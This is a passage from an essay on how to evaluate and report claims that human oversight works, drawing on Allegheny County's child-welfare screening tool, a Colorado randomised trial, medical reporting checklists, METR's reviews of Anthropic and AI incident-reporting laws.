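Cheng, Stapleton and their colleagues first reported that workers reduced the racial disparity the tool would have produced on its own. The county then told them that one child sometimes had several identities in their data, and it sent a new dataset, so they repeated every calculation. In the table, a "gap" is the screen-in rate for Black children minus the rate for white children, and accuracy is measured against the tool's own targets.

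| | First analysis | Re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Children reported after the launch | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Gap before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Gap with staff using the tool | 9.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Gap if the tool had decided alone | 20.0 points | 17.9 points |
| Accuracy of staff using the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Accuracy if the tool had decided alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The main finding held because, in both analyses, the tool alone would have produced a much larger gap. The accuracy comparison reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about whether staff or the tool were more accurate. A reader who saw only the first analysis could have concluded that human review made decisions fairer but less accurate.

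The size of the reduction depends on the assumption that the tool would have screened in every child it rated high-risk. Those children were 58 percent of the total, a larger share than staff screened in. If the tool had screened in only the children in the mandatory range, the gap would have been 11.7 points, still larger than the staff's 7.1.

The re-analysis also supports a less flattering account, in which staff kept the tool's larger disparity from affecting decisions mostly by deciding much as they had before. The gap in their decisions was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 with it.

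None of these gaps shows how much of the difference in treatment was unjustified. As Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out, nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in each group, so a narrower gap could mean either better or worse protection for children.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the US Department of Justice worried that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities, according to HRDAG (2023), a human-rights data group that examined the tool with the ACLU. The original model used behavioural-health records, and a parent can't erase a past diagnosis. A screener could decide that an old record no longer matters. But De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions by race and neighbourhood poverty, not by disability, so their study doesn't show whether screeners do this.

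### The county's before-and-after evaluations

The county decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, and hired Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince to evaluate the tool. They compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the tool's first four months of use because during that time it scored only families with a child already in the county's records.

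The main measure was the share of investigations that were "accurate", which rose from 42.9 to 46.6 percent. In an interrupted time series analysis, the share jumped immediately by 10.2 percentage points, then fell by 0.28 points a month relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, about half the initial jump would be gone after 18 months, though the change in trend was not statistically significant.

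An investigation counted as accurate if it led to further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. If 100 investigations lead to action for 30 children, and 10 of the other 70 are reported again, accuracy is 40 percent. If the investigators became worse at recognising children who needed help, and 20 of the 70 were reported again, accuracy would rise to 50 percent. For children whom staff had screened out, a new report counted as a mistake. The county urges caution about racial differences in that measure, because biased reporting could make a correct decision to screen out a Black child look wrong.

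Nearly all of the improvement was among white children, whose accuracy rate rose from 39.3 to 46.4 percent, while the rate for Black children stayed at about 47 percent. The county's summary also reports a smaller racial gap in case openings. This is a real reduction in disparity, but a critic of the child-welfare system might not welcome it, because it happened partly through more white children having cases opened.

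Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, studied a later version of the tool, using data up to March 2021. They added a comparison with reports that the county must investigate by law, where the score plays no part in the decision. After the tool arrived, the share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20 percent for discretionary reports and 18 percent for mandatory ones, so something other than the tool probably explains most of the fall. Removals within 180 days fell by 2.7 percentage points for investigated discretionary reports and 1.5 points for mandatory ones, which leaves 1.2 points that the tool might explain. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes, or tell what would have happened without COVID-19.

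Both evaluations measure the combined effect of the tool, the staff and the new rules. The tool never made decisions alone, so neither evaluation can show what human review contributed.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five workers discussed each report and had to reach a unanimous decision. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered households with 4,681 children. It randomly assigned each household to have its scores available to the team or hidden from it, and households that were reported again stayed in the same group. Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with statewide hospital records, which avoids using the agency's own decisions to judge whether those decisions were good.

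Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the declines was significant at the 5 percent level. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index. The trial is therefore moderately strong evidence that the score helped, and much better evidence of a causal effect than the Allegheny comparisons over time.

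Teams with the tool seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families, or more of those with high scores. The children they screened out had less harm on the index later, and investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without the tool. Family structure and changes over time came up slightly more often in notes from the teams' discussions. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a family's history, which let the team concentrate on the new report.

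The trial randomised access to the score, but people made the decisions in every group because the law ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Teams with the score did slightly better than this algorithm-only rule, even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, but the difference could be due to chance.

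### How the trial changes the picture in Allegheny

The trial supports the finding that staff can use a score without always following it. It also supports the idea that a score can improve the choice of which families to investigate without increasing the number of investigations, which also stayed fairly steady in Allegheny.

In the Colorado trial, children benefited even though decisions moved no closer to the scores, which is a reason not to judge the Allegheny tool by how closely staff follow it. Decisions in Allegheny did move closer to the scores, and in its 2019 summary the county treats disagreement with them as a limit on what the tool can achieve. The Colorado trial also found no significant change in repeat reports, even though harm in the hospital records fell, so repeat reports may be a poor measure of children's safety. The Allegheny evaluations relied on them heavily.

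The trial's findings on race support the county less than the county has suggested. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) describes "striking alignment" between three studies that found smaller racial disparities. Two used Allegheny's own data, so they are not independent. The third is an early version of the Colorado trial, and the county lists that trial's reduction in hospitalisation disparities as statistically significant. Grimon and Mills have since found an error in how their software ran that test, and they no longer consider the reduction distinguishable from zero. They still find that the score reduced investigations of low-risk Black children, but the trial included only 170 Black children.

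The trial doesn't show whether staff catch wrong scores, because it had no comparable fault. It also didn't test a mandatory flag or a supervisor's approval. Colorado's teams might catch errors that a single screener would miss, or members might talk each other out of justified doubts.

Staff in both counties had information that the model lacked, especially the content of the new report, and this is probably a support factor for human review. About two thirds of US states already use a version of one manual risk-assessment tool (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), and a computed score may add less there.

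The table rates the evidence for each kind of claim. It lists claims that human review serves as a check on the score separately from claims that the score helps staff.

| Kind of claim | Human review as a check on the score | The score as an aid to staff |
|---|---|---|
| This can happen | Strong: staff screened in families whose displayed scores were far too low | Strong: in Colorado, access to the score changed what teams discussed |
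| This is how often it happened here | Strong for overrides (39% of reports in the mandatory range); weak for *correct* overrides | Moderate: the counts are large, but "accuracy" depends on a doubtful measure |
| The mechanism caused this outcome | None: no study traces a single child's case | None, for the same reason |
| It works on average here | Moderate for limiting racial disparity; weak for accuracy, where the result reversed | Weak in Allegheny; moderate in Colorado |
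| It works by this route | Weak to moderate: staff had other information, but nobody varied their access to it | Weak to moderate: better targeting in Colorado, with small changes in discussion notes |
| It will work elsewhere | Weak: the Colorado comparison with an algorithm alone is a calculation | Moderate for similar agencies whose staff have information the model lacks; weak for others |

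## Standards for writing and reading a deployment report

Researchers could redo their calculations for Allegheny County because the county had disclosed a fault and shared its data. For most deployments, readers have only the published report, so what they can conclude depends on what it includes. The standard proposed below combines guidelines from medicine and social science, and nobody has tested it on AI oversight mechanisms.

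### What to borrow from medicine

CARE is a 13-item checklist for doctors who write up the treatment of a single patient, which makes it the closest model for an incident investigation. EQUATOR Network's *The CARE reporting checklist* includes items for a timeline, the other diagnoses considered, any changes in treatment with the reasons for them, unexpected events and, where appropriate, the patient's own view. At Larkfield, the equivalent of the patient's view would be the reviewer's account of what was on the screen. CARE has no item for how the author chose the patient.

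SQUIRE 2.0 covers projects to improve healthcare, such as a new checking procedure on a hospital ward. EQUATOR Network's *The SQUIRE reporting checklist* requires authors to describe the change in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and to explain how they established whether it caused the results. It also requires them to report missing data, unintended consequences, modifications made during the project, and the funder's role.

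DECIDE-AI is for early, small-scale studies of AI systems that help clinicians make decisions about real patients. Reports that follow it identify the version of the system, say how often users departed from its advice and why, and list every modification with its date, its rationale and any change in outcomes afterwards. Some of the experts who wrote it thought that changing a system mid-study made the results hard or impossible to interpret, while others pointed out that early studies exist to improve the system. Reporting each change is a sensible compromise, and dates for Governor's four versions would have made Deng's results easier to interpret. DECIDE-AI makes a comparison group optional, which suits an early study but is too lenient for a report that credits oversight with preventing harm.

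These guidelines govern reporting, and an author can describe a useless comparison in perfect detail.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting format for AI agents. Its "deployment profile" gives an agent's reliability with human review, the amount of review required, the cost, and the assumptions behind these figures. The researchers choose the cheapest review policy that meets a target, then test it on cases they did not use to choose it. In one test, two AI systems audited patients' records with almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent, the first needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and the second 29.6 percent, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 cases. Deployment reports should also give the reviewers' workload beside the results. But a profile depends on its assumptions about reviewers, and reliability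 will be lower if the actual reviewers are less accurate than assumed.

### Plans and shared evidence in qualitative research

Social scientists have tried two further safeguards. *Preregistration* means filing a dated plan before seeing the results. For process tracing, the plan would list the records each explanation predicts. *Data transparency* means giving readers access to the evidence behind a claim, such as interview notes. In 2014, editors of leading political science journals committed to requiring it. Many scholars who worked with interviews and archives objected, and more than a thousand political scientists signed a petition for a delay.

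One objection to publishing interviews and transcripts is confidentiality. An employee who describes a colleague's mistake may lose their job if the interview becomes public, and an agent's transcript may contain a client's records. Defenders reply that authors can redact the material or restrict access to it. This works for most logs, but less well for interviews at a company with three reviewers, where removing the names would not conceal who was speaking.

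Another objection is that preparing a hundred interviews for other people to read can take months. Authors can reduce the work by sharing only the passages that support disputed claims. Larkfield wouldn't need to publish a year of logs to support its account of one refusal, although a reader would then have to trust its choice of excerpts.

Critics also argue that fixed plans suit experiments better than exploratory work, in which researchers often discover the right question halfway through. Flyvbjerg, for example, could not have planned for what he learned about Aalborg's chamber of industry and commerce. The usual reply is that researchers may change a plan as long as they date and explain each change. Incident investigators already know the outcome when they start, but they can still date their predictions about what the records will show. The objection is a good reason to let researchers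 depart from their plans, but it doesn't justify working without a dated plan.

### What every report should contain

Authors should state who chose the deployment, from how many candidates, and whether they already knew the results when they chose it. If this information is missing, readers should assume that a company writing about itself picked a success. Its report can still show that something is possible, but readers shouldn't apply its rates to other deployments.

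A report should describe **the mechanism, with versions and dates**, including the model under oversight, any model that does the overseeing, the reviewers' instructions, and which activity the mechanism covered. Coverage is easy to overlook. An eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, from May 2025 to April 2026, affected contractors' chats (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A study of the classifiers' accuracy during those months could have been right about every chat they checked and still have led readers to overestimate the protection. If a report omits versions, readers should treat its result as an average over unknown systems that may no longer be in use. If it doesn't state coverage, they shouldn't assume that the mechanism checked everything.

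A report should give a total alongside any count of events, because the count alone shows only that the events happened. It should also explain how failures were looked for. Without that explanation, "no incidents" means only "no incidents that anyone noticed". Missing answers need reporting too. METR's (2026) review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report found that the company had counted one missing survey response as a negative one. In a survey of ten people, the missing answer could be the only "yes".

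METR found the evidence in that section inadequate but still agreed with its conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, because other evidence had since appeared. The other gaps on this list likewise remove support for a claim without showing that it is false.

Authors should state what they compared the results with and why the two are comparable. If a report has no comparison, readers should disregard its causal claims and treat it as a description of what happened.

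A deployment report should list rival explanations for the outcome and give the evidence against each. The list should at least cover other safeguards, other changes made at the same time, chance, and the possibility that there was no danger. If the report considers none of these, a reader can check whether the published figures rule any of them out. If the figures don't, the causal claim is only an opinion.

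A deployment report should describe failures and changes during the study, including harmful actions that got through, harmless ones that reviewers blocked, steps that reviewers skipped, and versions that engineers abandoned. If nothing changed, the authors should say so. If a report doesn't mention failures or changes, readers have no reason to assume there were none.

**Conditions for transfer.** Authors should list the conditions the mechanism depended on, such as the reviewers' workload, information and authority, and describe a setting where they would expect it to fail. Without this information, another organization has only a hypothesis that the mechanism will work in its own setting, and should test it there with planted errors before relying on it.

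A deployment report should state who wrote it, who paid for it, and who could edit, redact or block it. If a company's report on its own product leaves this out, readers should assume that the company had complete control over the text.

### Redaction and veto

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about AI research at Anthropic, and both open with the terms of publication. In its review of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

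The longer companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows why the second right matters. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

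A reader therefore has METR's conclusions but can't check much of their basis, because it is hidden. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one, which may be METR's view. It is still safer to treat the conclusions as expert testimony and to ask how often METR would reach them if they were wrong.

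Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Disclosing the terms doesn't meet this objection, because readers learn how much evidence is missing but still can't see it. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because readers can't allow for a redaction they don't know about.

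The terms of METR's other work in 2026 varied widely:

- For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) drafted a summary under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.
- For the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic had a veto.
- For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four participating companies could not block publication. But any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left.

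If a company can withhold reviews, the ones it publishes are weaker evidence, even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose an outside reviewer approves 90 percent of safe systems and 30 percent of unsafe ones, and a reader initially thinks a system is 50 percent likely to be safe. If the company can't block the review, an approval raises the reader's estimate to 75 percent. Now suppose the company can quietly commission three reviews and publish only a favourable one. If the reviewers make mistakes independently, at least one will approve 99.9 percent of safe systems and 65.7 percent of unsafe ones. A published approval then raises the reader's estimate only to 60 percent.

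Financial ties are the more familiar concern about an evaluator's independence, but working relationships can also influence its reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR says on its website that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It acknowledges in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Few organizations disclose this much about their judgment calls, and a reader shouldn't trust METR less than an evaluator that discloses nothing.

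### Match the verb to the evidence

Many overstatements come down to one verb. The table gives wording for Larkfield that fits different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| Losses fell after review began, and other causes remain possible | "The start of review *was followed by* a fall in losses" |
| The log shows that a refusal blocked a command | "The refusal *stopped* the command" |
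| The log also shows that no lock or backup would have saved the data | "The refusal *prevented* the loss" |
| Review was one of several causes, and its share is unknown | "Review *contributed to* the fall in losses" |
| A randomised trial at Larkfield found a clear effect | "Review *reduced* losses at Larkfield between January and June" |
| Trials at varied sites found similar effects | "Review *reduces* losses where clients give written instructions" |

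"Contributed to" is a causal claim and needs evidence that review made some difference, although authors often choose it because it sounds modest. Tense also matters, because "reduces" generalises beyond the one place and period that "reduced" describes. Even "was followed by" can lead readers to infer a cause, so the same sentence should mention anything else that changed.

Authors should choose an accurate verb and give the reason for any doubt, such as an update to the agent in the same week, rather than just adding "may". "Review may reduce losses" is compatible with almost any result, including no effect.

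### What incident laws require

California's SB 53 also requires developers of the most advanced models to report incidents to the state. According to the text on CounselStack, the reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours for the most urgent risks, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

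| Law | Usual deadline | Required content |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, internal use or not |
| New York, RAISE Act (as passed in 2025) | 72 hours | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | No list of fields in the Act, but the provider must investigate after reporting |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | No fixed number of days in the Act | Relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures |

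The details on either state's list of reporting requirements wouldn't be enough to show what caused an incident. Suppose a Larkfield reviewer approved a command that caused a reportable disaster. The company could comply by giving the date, the legal category and one sentence about the approval. An official would learn that such a failure can happen, but not which version of the agent was running, what the reviewer saw, or whether another safeguard should have stopped the command. The company could include this information in its description, but it wouldn't have to.

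The European rules go further. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report a harm once it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must then investigate and, until it has informed the authorities, must not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This restriction helps preserve the system for re-runs. But a provider could establish the causal link without explaining why human oversight failed.

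For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act gives the details. Companies that sign it agree to report the chain of events, the model involved, a root-cause analysis that includes any failure of safeguards, and related patterns such as near misses. Of all these requirements, the code's come closest to supporting process tracing, though they do not include a comparison or the total number of uses.

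The short American forms are defensible as initial alerts, since nobody can trace a complicated failure in 72 hours, but they don't require a fuller account later. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't obtain the reports companies submit in California through records requests, and that even the versions for legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will produce a report on the incidents submitted to it. Because the office collects reports only of failures, its report can't show how often oversight works.

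A regulator could learn more by requesting the complete record of one case. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* recommends that organizations practise producing such a record by reconstructing a recent decision within a fixed time. The record would contain timestamped inputs, outputs and human edits, the exact system and settings used, the sources that shaped the result, and the people responsible for checking it. An organization that can't produce the record has found a gap in its controls, though it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. To support a counterfactual claim, the record would also need a saved copy of the agent's state so that investigators could re-run the agent.

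### A checklist, tried on an invented report

Suppose the hospital from the previous examples adopts human review and publishes this account:

> In May we began requiring a member of staff to approve every deletion by our records agent. Damaging deletions fell from 14 in April to 5 in June. Review reduces damaging deletions by 64 percent, and it prevented nine in June alone. On 12 June it saved a ward's appointment list when a reviewer refused a command. Other hospitals can expect the same protection. An independent consultancy has checked our findings.

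| Question | What the hospital provides |
|---|---|
| Why this deployment, and who chose it? | Nothing |
| What ran, in which version, when, and on what activity? | A starting month and "every deletion", but no model or version |
| How many events, out of how many, and how did anyone find them? | Two counts, with no totals or method of detection |
| What is the comparison? | One earlier month; the figure for May is missing |
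| Which rival explanations did the authors test? | None |
| What failed or changed during the study? | Five damaging deletions in June, with no explanation of how they got past review |
| Where would the mechanism fail? | Nothing, despite the promise to other hospitals |
| Who wrote it, who paid, and who could edit, redact or block it? | An unnamed consultancy on unknown terms |
| Does each verb match the evidence? | No: "reduces", "prevented", "saved" and "can expect" all go too far |

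The missing request totals could account for the whole drop. If the agent made 7,000 requests in April and 2,500 in June, the rate was 20 damaging deletions per 10,000 requests in both months. Even if the totals were equal and review had no effect, a split of the 19 deletions at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. And if the hospital introduced review because April had been unusually bad, deletions would probably have fallen anyway.

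The hospital could honestly publish something like this instead:

> Staff recorded 14 damaging deletions in April and 5 in June, after we introduced review in May. We have not yet compared the number of requests or checked for unreported damage. On 12 June a reviewer refused a command to delete a ward's appointment list. We don't know whether a backup would have restored it. We paid the consultancy that checked our arithmetic, and we could have withheld its findings.

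This version is less impressive but much more useful to another hospital, which can see what to ask for next. The records department could probably add the request totals and the model version from its logs within a day. But it can't recover months of earlier data that nobody kept, so a department needs to plan the comparison before review begins.
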